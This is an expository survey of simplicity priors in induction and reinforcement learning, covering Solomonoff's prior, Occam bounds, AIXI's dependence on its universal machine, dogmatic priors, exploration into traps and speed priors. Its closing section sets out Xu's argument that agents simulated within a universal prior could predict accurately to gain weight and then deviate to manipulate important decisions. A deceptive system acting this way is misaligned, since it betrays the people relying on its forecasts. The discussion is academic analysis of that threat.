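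Usable approximations need not meet this condition. Each is a computable probability distribution, and Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence to which that distribution gives probability zero. A second approximation may give the same sequence positive probability.

In an example adapted from Neth, one learner is certain that the data are tosses of a fair coin. Another gives weight 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/2 to "zeros for ever". The data turn out to be all zeros. After ten digits, the first learner still forecasts another zero with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 0.9995. After a million digits, the first learner's forecast is still 0.5. It gives probability zero to the zeros continuing for ever, while the second learner gives this a probability of almost one.

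Even learners as crude as these can count as approximations of Solomonoff's prior, because Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor is such an approximation for some universal machine and some finite bound on computation. Neth also draws on a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, who show that a learner whose prior gives positive probability to something another learner's prior rules out must also give positive probability to the two of them ending in maximal disagreement on shared evidence. In the example, the second learner starts by giving this outcome a probability of one half.

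One could allow only approximations that agree on which sequences are impossible. But they would then all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. Another response is to treat the uncomputable prior as one's real opinion and the approximation as a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that a person or a physical machine can hold an uncomputable prior, though he grants that this depends on the hard question of what it is to have a prior.

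The dilemma seems sound against anyone who claims that the prior is both objective and usable, but it leaves room for a more limited kind of agreement between learners. If two computable mixtures both give the true source a positive weight, their forecasts converge to that source's probabilities, and so to each other, even if the learners use different machines.

### Natural machines and physical measures

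If some universal machine were the natural one, the dependence on language would matter much less. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by assigning weights to machines. He reasoned that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to imitate. A machine given random input will sometimes imitate another, which on further random input may imitate a third. If the share of time that this chain spends at each machine converges, those shares are weights that do not depend on the starting machine.

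Suppose random input makes machine A imitate B with probability 1/1,024 and makes B imitate A with probability 1/8. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance, so the chain spends 128 times as long at A as at B. But Müller proved that no such stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. The method works only on some restricted sets of machines, which someone has to choose.

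Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, takes the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it, and a device of volume V gets a prior weight proportional to e^(−λV). Volume does not depend on a programming language, but the prior still requires a value for the constant λ. Özkural regards 1 as the unbiased value and allows that there may be physical reasons for a smaller one. For devices of 10 and 20 units, the prior favors the smaller by about 22,000 to 1 if λ = 1, but by less than 3 to 1 if λ = 0.1. Özkural also offers six alternatives to volume, based on energy and on energy multiplied by time, which need not rank devices in the same order.

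Using the universe as the reference computer would also make descriptions of everyday things enormous, because it is the lowest-level computer anyone could choose. To address this, Özkural proposes giving the learner a memory bank of prior knowledge about the problem, but this brings back a subjective choice. Özkural reports that Solomonoff once found an objective device and dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

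All Solomonoff priors are equally reliable in the limit, so an argument for choosing one universal machine over another has to appeal to something else. Sterkenburg observes that such arguments look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, which every computable method needs anyway. His observation seems fair to both proposals.

### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson ask how a preference for simple theories could help anyone find true ones. Kelly's answer is about the route to the truth. *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, an online account, presents the set-up as a game in which Nature picks a law and Science tries to guess it. Science may change its guess as information arrives, and it wins by converging on the law.

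Suppose a box can release marbles at any time, and a player must say how many it will ever release, knowing only that the number is finite. The simplest answer is the number seen so far. A player who always gives that answer changes it once for each marble. Another player answers "one" before any marble has appeared. If none ever appears, this player must eventually switch to "none" or stay wrong forever. But the first marble can still appear after the switch, which forces the player back to "one". This player has then changed answers twice, while the first player has changed only once.

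The argument's main attraction is that it does not assume the world is simple. But it concerns the worst case. If a marble had appeared at once, the bold player would have made no changes. The argument also supports a different kind of simplicity from Solomonoff's. It favors the answer that posits the fewest effects not yet seen, however long that answer is in any code.

### The Occam bound

Statistical learning theory offers a defence with numbers attached. A learner draws n examples independently from a fixed source, picks a hypothesis, and then faces new examples from the same source. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves an "Occam's razor bound" for this setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h on a list satisfies

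true error of h ≤ error of h on the sample + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here π(h) is a weight that the learner fixes before seeing the sample, and the weights sum to at most one.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a fixed hypothesis's error on the sample is lower than its true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). The proof allows a total probability δ of the learner being misled this way and assigns each hypothesis h the share π(h)·δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound. The probability that at least one hypothesis misleads the learner is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ.

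With the weights 2^(−length), 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin for a 20-bit hypothesis is √((13.9 + 3.0)/2000), or about 0.09. For a 200-bit hypothesis it is √((138.6 + 3.0)/2000), or about 0.27. If the 20-bit hypothesis gets 15% of the sample wrong, its true error is at most about 24%, while the bound for a 200-bit hypothesis that gets nothing wrong is about 27%. A learner who wants the best guarantee should therefore pick the shorter hypothesis despite its mistakes.

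The bound holds for any code that the learner fixes before seeing the data. If the learner had given the 200-bit hypothesis a 20-bit codeword in advance, its margin would also have been 0.09. Assigning the codeword after seeing the data invalidates the bound. For example, a table that lists the sample's 1,000 labels and outputs 0 everywhere else makes no errors on the sample. If the learner then gave it a one-bit codeword, its margin would be 0.04, although its true error could be one half.

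The bound works because short codewords are scarce. Only about a million hypotheses can have 20-digit codewords, so few bad ones have a chance to fit by luck. Aaronson gives the version that counts hypotheses in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If a true rule exists, a hypothesis that disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with it on m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any such hypothesis agrees on all m examples is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m times the number of hypotheses in the class. For 2^20 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and ε = 2%, this is about 0.2%.

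Aaronson relates the result to Hume's problem because it describes situations in which induction works with high probability. But the guarantee assumes that future examples come from the same source as past ones, and Hume asked what justifies that assumption.

Sterkenburg doubts the razor in Solomonoff's theory but defends a different one in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), where he applies "simple" to whole classes of hypotheses. A class shatters a set of points if its hypotheses can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the class of rules "label a number positive if it is above t" has VC dimension 1, because the rules can give a single point either label but cannot make the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. The dimension is 1 even though some values of t take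 a million digits to write, because this kind of simplicity does not depend on how the hypotheses are encoded.

If a hypothesis class has a low VC dimension and there are enough examples, the hypothesis that fits the sample best is probably close to the best in the class. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants this guarantee has a reason to choose a simpler class. Prior knowledge gives a reason to choose a more complex one, because a simple class may contain no good hypothesis. In a second paper, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to learners that trade fit against simplicity across many classes. He does not assume in either paper that the truth is simple.

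### No free lunch

If every possible labelling is equally likely, no learner beats any other. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show this for classification with a finite set of inputs and k possible labels. When every function from inputs to labels has equal weight, every algorithm has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on the inputs it has not seen, or one half with two labels, whatever the training data.

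As with the continuations of 0101, this is because the functions that fit the training data give each unseen input every label equally often.

Lattimore and Hutter reject the equal weighting. It implies that after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one. It also puts nearly all its weight on functions with no pattern, since fewer than one binary string in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself.

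They replace it with a rescaled version of Solomonoff's prior and prove that a free lunch then exists. There are 2^n inputs and two labels, and the learner has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs. For large enough n, some algorithm has an expected error below one half. If every label seen is 1, the algorithm predicts 1 for the rest. The function "always 1" keeps at least a fixed prior weight however large n becomes. Describing any other function that fits these labels requires specifying where it differs from "always 1", and the combined weight of these functions shrinks to zero as n grows. On all other data, the algorithm does at least as well as chance.

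Lattimore and Hutter call this proposition "extremely weak" and add that even under Solomonoff's prior, no algorithm is likely to do well if the training data are poorly chosen. They then offer a more capable algorithm for structured problems, though programs can only approximate it.

The proof also relies very little on simplicity. Suppose we give half the weight to "always 1" and spread the other half equally over all functions. An algorithm that answers 1 after seeing only 1s has an expected error of 0% in the first case and 50% in the second, for an average of 25%. The same calculation works if we replace "always 1" with any other function, however long its description. Lattimore and Hutter note that unequal weights alone are not enough to escape the theorem. For example, if the two unseen inputs always share a label, and that label is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the learner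 has seen, every algorithm still has an expected error of 50%. The prior must make one label more probable than another for at least one unseen input, given some possible training data. Length-based weights do this, and so do many others.

### An early experimental test

Experiments can help show which of these priors suits the problems people actually face. The computer scientist Geoffrey Webb published an early test, *Further Experimental Evidence Against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, in 1996. He started from decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about it. The trees were built by C4.5, then a standard program for the purpose.

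Webb's procedure added branches to a finished tree without changing how it classified any of the training examples. The new branches covered regions with no training examples, and he chose their labels on the assumption that similar objects tend to belong to the same class. Each comparison was therefore between a smaller and a larger tree that fitted the training data equally well, which is the case Ockham's razor is supposed to settle. The larger trees were on average more accurate on new cases across a range of common learning tasks.

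This is good evidence against tree size as a guide to accuracy, at least among trees near the size that C4.5 produces. It is much weaker evidence against simplicity priors in general. Webb's assumption about similar objects is also a preference among hypotheses, and for any finite set of trees, some code gives the preferred trees shorter descriptions.

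## Simplicity priors in agents that act

For a predictor, the invariance theorem limits the extra loss from a badly chosen universal machine to a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such theorem can hold for AIXI, whose actions partly determine which data it sees.

### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of any series of percepts, given the agent's actions. AIXI combines all environments in a class defined by computability into a universal mixture:

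ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t)

This is Solomonoff's mixture with actions as an extra input. The double bar separates the environment's outputs from the agent's actions, and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν.

The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h of actions and percepts, is the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

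V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) · E[ r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + … ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the futures that π and ν could produce together. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture:

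AIXI = the π that maximizes V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h)

The weights w(ν | h) are the posterior weights after the history h, so simplicity enters only through the prior weights 2^(−K(ν)). The agent then updates the weights by Bayes's theorem and chooses actions by expected reward.

An invented example shows how much those starting weights can matter. Each day an agent pulls one of two levers. The left lever always pays 0.5. The right lever always pays 1 in the "jackpot" environment and 0 in the "dud" environment. With γ = 0.9, pulling left forever is worth 0.5. Trying the right lever is worth 1 in the jackpot environment, where the agent stays with it, and 0.45 in the dud environment, where the agent loses a day's reward and returns to the left lever.

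If the jackpot environment has weight 1/8 and the dud environment has the other 7/8, trying the right lever is worth 0.52, so the agent tries it. If the jackpot environment has weight 1/16, trying the lever is worth only 0.48, and the agent never does. The two weights differ by one bit of description length. Halving the weight of the true hypothesis means a predictor could lose one more bit over all time, but if the jackpot environment is the true one, it makes this agent lose half the available reward every day.

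AIXI is even harder to approximate than Solomonoff's forecasts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that no computable series of guesses always settles on AIXI's actions, although one can settle on a policy whose value is as close to AIXI's as desired. Practical versions have to restrict the prior. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues used a prior over context trees, which predict the next symbol from the last few. A tree that uses only the last ten symbols cannot represent a rule that depends on an earlier one. The researchers approximated the best policy for this prior with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of working through them all.

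### Scoring agents across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the same weights into a measure of ability in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy is its value from the start, averaged over all computable environments by simplicity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

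The right-hand side is the value of π in the mixture, which AIXI maximizes. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score by definition, if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. No policy scores 0 or 1, because the sum includes one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's results in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine its score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Any prior over infinitely many environments has a similar effect, because its weights must shrink towards zero.

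Its other objection is that the score depends on the choice of machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that this may be the most worrying problem with the measure. It reports a test that uses random programs from a simple universal machine called BF as environments. Agents that the experimenters expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine did not qualitatively change the results. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the experimenters tried only one machine and its close variants.

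### What an agent learns about its own policy

One guarantee does carry over from prediction. If the true environment μ has positive weight in the mixture, then for any policy π,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0, with probability one, as π acts in μ

This result is called on-policy value convergence. An agent that keeps following a policy learns to estimate correctly how much reward that policy will bring.

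Once the policy is fixed, the agent and the environment together produce a single sequence of actions and percepts, so dominance applies as it does in prediction. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem then implies that the mixture's forecasts of the whole future converge to the true ones. Since a value is an average of rewards between 0 and 1, the value under the mixture and the true value differ by at most the largest difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones.

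The theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. In the lever example, both environments predict 0.5 for the left lever. An agent that always pulls left therefore forecasts its rewards perfectly from the first day, but its beliefs about the right lever never change.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that this failure occurs whatever positive weights a Bayesian agent of this kind gives to the computable environments. There is always some computable environment in which the agent never comes to act optimally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof that starts from an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2. The other begins a detour without reward, and detours that begin later last longer, so starting one at step t has a value of at most 1/t.

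Suppose the agent took detours infinitely often. Its true value at the start of each detour would shrink towards zero, and by on-policy convergence so would its estimate of that value. But the agent could always get 1/2 in the true environment by avoiding the detour, and because that environment is deterministic, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. The estimate therefore cannot fall below w/2, which is a contradiction. So the agent takes only finitely many detours.

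Another environment could behave the same way until after that last detour, then give a reward of 1 for the abandoned action. The agent would keep collecting 1/2 and never discover the higher reward. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". A different prior may change when the last detour happens, but there is a last detour under every prior.

### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent at least explores for a while. Leike and Hutter show that some universal priors prevent exploration almost entirely. Choose any computable policy π, which will serve as the dogma, and a small number ε. Let the environment ν behave exactly like an ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays 0 for ever. The dogmatic prior gives a large weight to this punishing environment:

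ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Because ξ′ contains ξ, it still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, and it therefore counts as a universal mixture.

ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so the ratio of their weights stays at 1 to ε. The agent could get evidence against the punishment only by departing from π. The table shows the agent's choice when ε is 0.01 and the agent expects a value of 0.3 (an invented figure) from following π.

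| Component | Share of the weight | Value of following π | Value of departing from π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment ν | 0.990 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture ξ | 0.010 | 0.3 | At most 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | At most 0.0099 |

The agent follows π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. If it expects almost nothing from π, it may deviate because it has little to lose.

The same mixture would be almost harmless if it were used only for prediction. It gives every series of percepts at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ gives it, so when ε is 0.01 its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most 7.6 bits. A predictor that wrongly expected a disaster would see that none had happened, but the agent avoids the only action that could reveal its error.

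Leike and Hutter apply the construction to several standard problems. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy π predicts only every third digit correctly. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior then earns 1/3 on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. Given a row of slot machines, such an AIXI can stay forever at any one that pays something on average. However, an agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting digits, because no later punishment can deter it.

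Their "indifference prior" disables an agent with a finite lifetime in another way. The universal machine reads m random bits before the rest of the program, where m is the number of steps in the agent's life. If the agent's actions are 0 and 1, the machine swaps them at each step where the corresponding bit is 1. Whichever action the agent picks, the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI has no reason to prefer one to another.

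A third bad prior affects AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that Hutter designed. AIXItl searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a program does not overestimate the value of its own policy. It then follows the verified program with the highest estimate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a universal machine that also searches standard arithmetic for a contradiction and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary one. But verifying any program would require a proof that the search never succeeds, and Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl verifies no programs and has none to follow.

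### Pareto optimality and rigged scores

Before these results, AIXI had two well-known claims to optimality. One was Pareto optimality, which Hutter proved in 2002. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments contains all computable ones. Take the policy of doing nothing. Any rival that does better in some environment must do something at some point in some history. We can write a program for an environment that repeats the percepts of that history until the point where the rival first does something, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent does nothing there and 0 forever otherwise. Doing nothing beats the rival in this environment, so no rival can do at least as well in every environment and better in some. The argument works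 for any policy, even an uncomputable one, because the program has to store only a finite history and one action. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

The other claim, that AIXI has the maximal Legg-Hutter score, depends on using the same machine to define the agent's prior and the measure. If we keep the measure fixed and change the prior, AIXI can score very close to the minimum. Some computable policy scores that low, because it can store the worst actions for the first k steps in a table, and discounting makes later rewards negligible if k is large. A dogmatic prior can force AIXI to copy that policy for k steps, even though AIXI still maximizes expected reward under that prior.

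We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. If the measure gives weight 0.99 to an environment in which AIXI's usual first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. On a suitable machine, even a policy that does nothing scores as close to the maximum as we like.

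### AIXI relative to its machine

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since its actions depend on the choice of universal machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) correctly states the guarantee that remains, which is that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior, although AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment. The paper also calls this prior "not an arbitrary choice" because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That argument supports weights of the form 2^(−length), but it doesn't determine which universal machine to use, and a machine can be built on which dogmatic weights also have this form.

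One response is to rule out the machines behind these bad priors as unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but a general test is hard to find. One candidate is to require short interpreters in both directions between the agent's machine and a reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The test may also fail to exclude the dogmatic machine, because both interpreters can be short. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the reference machine's programs once a seven-digit prefix is added to them. In the other direction, the interpreter needs little more than descriptions of the reference machine, the number ε and the policy π, which has a short description if it is "do nothing".

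Another response is to narrow the class of environments. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally in a class of environments with finitely many states where the agent can always get back to any state. This holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class positive probability, but the proof also requires the agent to look further ahead as time passes. Exploring everything takes a limited number of steps, and these become a negligible part of the future the agent cares about as it looks further ahead. If the agent always looks the same distance ahead, a dogmatic prior can trap it even in this class.

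*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general goals. It notes that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in a vast range of environments, because the usual simplifying assumptions can't be made.

### Adding exploration

A designer can keep the broad class and change how the agent acts. The target is then asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's value to approach the best value still attainable. Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined a weak form of it in 2011, which concerns only the average shortfall:

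(1/t) · Σ [ V*(μ, h_k) − V(π, μ, h_k) ] → 0, summing over steps k = 1 to t

V*(μ, h_k) is the highest value that any policy can achieve in the true environment μ, starting from the agent's history h_k. The agent may make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as the share of its time they take up tends to zero.

Lattimore's agent BayesExp achieves this on any universal machine, provided its horizon grows more slowly than time. At each decision, BayesExp calculates the most information it could expect to gain about the environment by exploring. If this exceeds a threshold, it explores for a full horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of AIXI's policy. The threshold shrinks towards zero, so even a small expected gain eventually triggers exploration if it persists. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, if a single departure settled whether the punishment is real, finding out would yield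 about 0.08 bits. BayesExp therefore explores once its threshold falls below that amount, however much reward it expects to lose.

Thompson sampling explores by drawing one environment at random according to the posterior weights, following the best policy for that environment for a full horizon, and then drawing again. Under the same dogmatic prior, up to one draw in a hundred selects an environment without the punishment. If the best policy for that environment departs from the dogma, the agent departs too, and a single reward above zero rules out the punishing environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling shrinks to zero in every environment of a countable class, for any prior that gives every environment positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends adding this kind of exploration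 to reduce AIXI's dependence on its prior.

However, exploring can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.999 on every pull, and exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and gives up about 1 unit of reward. According to a calculation in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Thompson sampling tries about half of the other machines before it finds the best one, losing about 500 units. If an agent's prior is reasonable, leaving some options unexplored can therefore be reasonable too.

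Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a stronger guarantee for a different kind of agent. Their agent, AIQI, keeps no model of its environment and instead puts a prior on rules that predict its future reward from the history and the next action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but acts at random with a small fixed probability. For any chosen ε, a suitable version of AIQI eventually comes within ε of the best attainable value and stays there, with probability one. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this in all computable environments if ε is below 1/4. The same proof method covers Self-AIXI, an agent that also keeps a prior over its own policies, if random exploration is added.

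The guarantee for AIQI requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's class of prediction rules must include the correct rule for its own future rewards, which depend on how the agent will act. AIXI also keeps one advantage in that it can learn to act optimally from data produced by another policy whenever any policy can. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes fails at this, because it learns how much reward the other policy would earn rather than how much it could earn itself.

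### Traps

Asymptotic optimality is a seriously flawed standard because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's present position, however the agent got there. Suppose one of two buttons leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. After an agent presses the wrong button, no policy can earn any reward, so the agent's shortfall is zero from then on and it counts as asymptotically optimal.

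An asymptotically optimal agent may have to enter traps. Something that looks like a trap might contain a large reward, and an agent that never checks will fall short in environments where the reward is there. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must explore even when its beliefs imply that doing so will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Random exploration has the same problem. Kim and Lee's theorem allows AIQI to act at random on one step in a thousand if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. Suppose there are two actions and one is always fatal. Even if AIQI never chooses the fatal action on purpose, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking it at random on each step. AIQI is then more than 99% likely to die within 10,000 steps, and the guarantee still holds.

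The alternative is to assume that mistakes can be repaired. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy loses less and less, as t grows, than one that followed the best policy throughout. In recoverable environments, and under mild conditions on discounting, if an agent's expected shortfall shrinks to zero, so does its average regret per step. Regret here compares the agent's total reward with that of the best policy from the start, so entering a trap would count against it. Thompson sampling achieves this vanishing average regret. But recoverability is a demanding assumption for an agent with a fixed discount factor such as 0.9. Its horizon never gets longer, so the environment has to let it repair its mistakes faster and faster over time.

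## Charging hypotheses for running time

Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so a 20-digit program gets the same weight whether it prints its output at once or after a trillion years. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the prior assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't match our intuitive idea of simplicity. He proposed a "speed prior", which starts from the same weights but reduces them for slower programs.

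### Length plus the logarithm of time

The speed prior builds on a measure of complexity called Kt, due to Leonid Levin:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p, x) }, over all programs p that print x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time increases the penalty as much as adding one bit to the program.

Suppose two programs print the same string. One has 20 digits and needs 2^40 steps, about a trillion. The other has 40 digits and needs 2^10 steps, about a thousand. The 20-digit program ranks first under Kolmogorov complexity. Under Kt, which also counts running time, the 40-digit program ranks first, with a score of 40 + 10 = 50 against 20 + 40 = 60.

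The logarithm comes from a way of searching for programs. In phase i of the search, we run every program of up to i digits, giving a program of length l at most 2^(i − l) steps. A program finishes in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. The 40-digit program therefore first finishes in phase 50, and the 20-digit program in phase 60. Completing 60 phases takes about 1,200 times as many steps as completing 50, so Kt roughly measures how long we would have to search for an explanation. The search always succeeds eventually because some program contains a copy of x. Kt is therefore computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

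### Two speed priors

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn Kt into a prior by dividing each term of Solomonoff's sum by the program's running time:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x)

Schmidhuber's own prior, S_Fast, uses the phases of the search. Phase i has weight 2^(−i), and each program that prints x in that phase contributes a further 2^(−length). Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this comes to

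S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2·length(p)) / t(p, x)

Length counts twice here, because a longer program also finishes in a later phase. The formulas give a slightly surprising result for the two programs above.

| Program | Solomonoff's prior | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits, 2^40 steps | 2^(−20) | 2^(−60) | 2^(−80) |
| 40 digits, 2^10 steps | 2^(−40) | 2^(−50) | 2^(−90) |

S_Kt prefers the faster program, but Schmidhuber's prior still prefers the shorter one.

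*The New AI* bases the speed prior on the postulate that the total probability of all strings that no program can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t. Both priors satisfy this postulate. For S_Kt, every program for such a string runs for more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^(−length)/t, and by the Kraft inequality these weights sum to at most 1/t.

### What a speed prior can learn

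Dominance still gives a regret bound, but it now grows with the data because printing more digits takes more time. Suppose a 20-digit program takes n² steps to print the first n digits of a sequence. After about a million digits (2^20), it has run for 2^40 steps, so S_Kt gives those digits a probability of at least 2^(−60). A learner that always guesses the more probable digit has then made at most 60 errors. Under Solomonoff's prior, the limit stays at 20 however long the sequence is.

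A program prints a sequence in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors make only logarithmically many errors on any sequence that a program can print this quickly.

Their result for sources that involve chance covers only S_Kt. If a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, then after n digits

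expected loss of S_Kt − L ≤ 2D + 2√(L · D)

where L is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the source, and D grows at most in proportion to log n. The extra loss per digit therefore shrinks to zero.

This proof fails for S_Fast because S_Fast penalizes length twice. A typical sequence of n coin tosses has no description much shorter than n bits. S_Kt gives it a probability of about 2^(−n), reduced by a factor that depends on running time, so S_Kt loses little more than someone who knows the coin is fair. The corresponding bound for S_Fast is about 2^(−2n), which allows an extra loss of n bits and so guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no comparable guarantee for random sources, but leave the question open.

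### Computable, but slowly

S_Fast is easier to compute than S_Kt, which compensates for the double charge. After k phases of the search, the programs that have not yet finished can add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast but might add as much as 2/(k + 1) to S_Kt. After 50 phases, these limits are about 10^(−15) and 0.04. Filan and colleagues show that a program can approximate S_Fast to any chosen relative accuracy in exponential time. Their algorithm for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the length of the string.

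Neither S_Fast nor S_Kt is practical to compute. For a string of 100 digits, the proven upper limit on the number of steps for S_Fast includes a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. On sequences that a program prints in polynomial time, the computation time falls to polynomial for S_Fast and exponential for S_Kt.

No algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time on every string. If one could, Putnam's diagonal construction would give a polynomial-time sequence on which a learner using it is always wrong, which contradicts the logarithmic limit on the learner's errors.

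A learner can reduce the computation it needs by fixing a time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that runs in polynomial time but can only learn sources within limits set beforehand. S_Kt needs no preset limits, but this generality requires much more computation.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

Another motive for charging for time is that hypotheses in Solomonoff's prior might contain agents who try to manipulate its forecasts, as Paul Christiano argued. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops this argument in detail, in five steps.

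1. **Short programs can simulate whole worlds.** Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, takes only a few bytes to specify and can produce very complicated patterns. Xu guesses that a world able to produce intelligent life would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes, including its starting position and a rule for reading output from it.
2. **Some of these worlds contain agents with goals.** Evolution seems likely to occur in many worlds, and running time is free, so the program can wait for it.
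3. **The agents can work out their position.** If they find that their physics is very simple, they can infer that their world is a hypothesis in the universal prior of learners elsewhere.
4. **They can control some of the output.** The program reads its forecasts from some part of the simulated world. The agents can look for the parts that a short program would be likely to read and write their own message there.
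5. **They have a reason to predict well and then deviate.** By matching a learner's data they gain weight in its posterior, which they can use to influence an important decision.

The best explanation of our data could pass through another world, odd as that may seem. Xu offers an analogy with an invented version of Python in which one must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write a long program is then an indirect one, which is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a command that runs it.

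The agents' world only has to be simple enough to compete with the true hypothesis, which must specify both our physics and the place in our universe where the learner's data come from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true hypothesis needs 500 bits for the physics and 300 to locate a particular camera. The rival hypothesis, which describes the agents' world, needs 500 bits for its own physics, 100 to locate a signal that the agents made easy to find, and another 150 because the agents imitate this camera with a probability of only 2^(−150). The totals are 800 and 750 bits, so the rival starts with 2^50 times the weight of the true hypothesis.

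Xu thinks the agents could save binary digits by concentrating on learners worth influencing. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion learners use a universal machine that favors the agents' world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other learners and decisions would multiply the agents' weight by 10^9 to 10^12, saving 30 to 40 binary digits.

### Replies to the argument

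Xu argues that the program specifies only the laws of a world, and that the deviation from correct prediction follows from the plans of the agents who evolve there. The program therefore needs no instruction to lie, which is Xu's answer to the obvious objection that "predict correctly, then lie" must take longer to state than "predict correctly".

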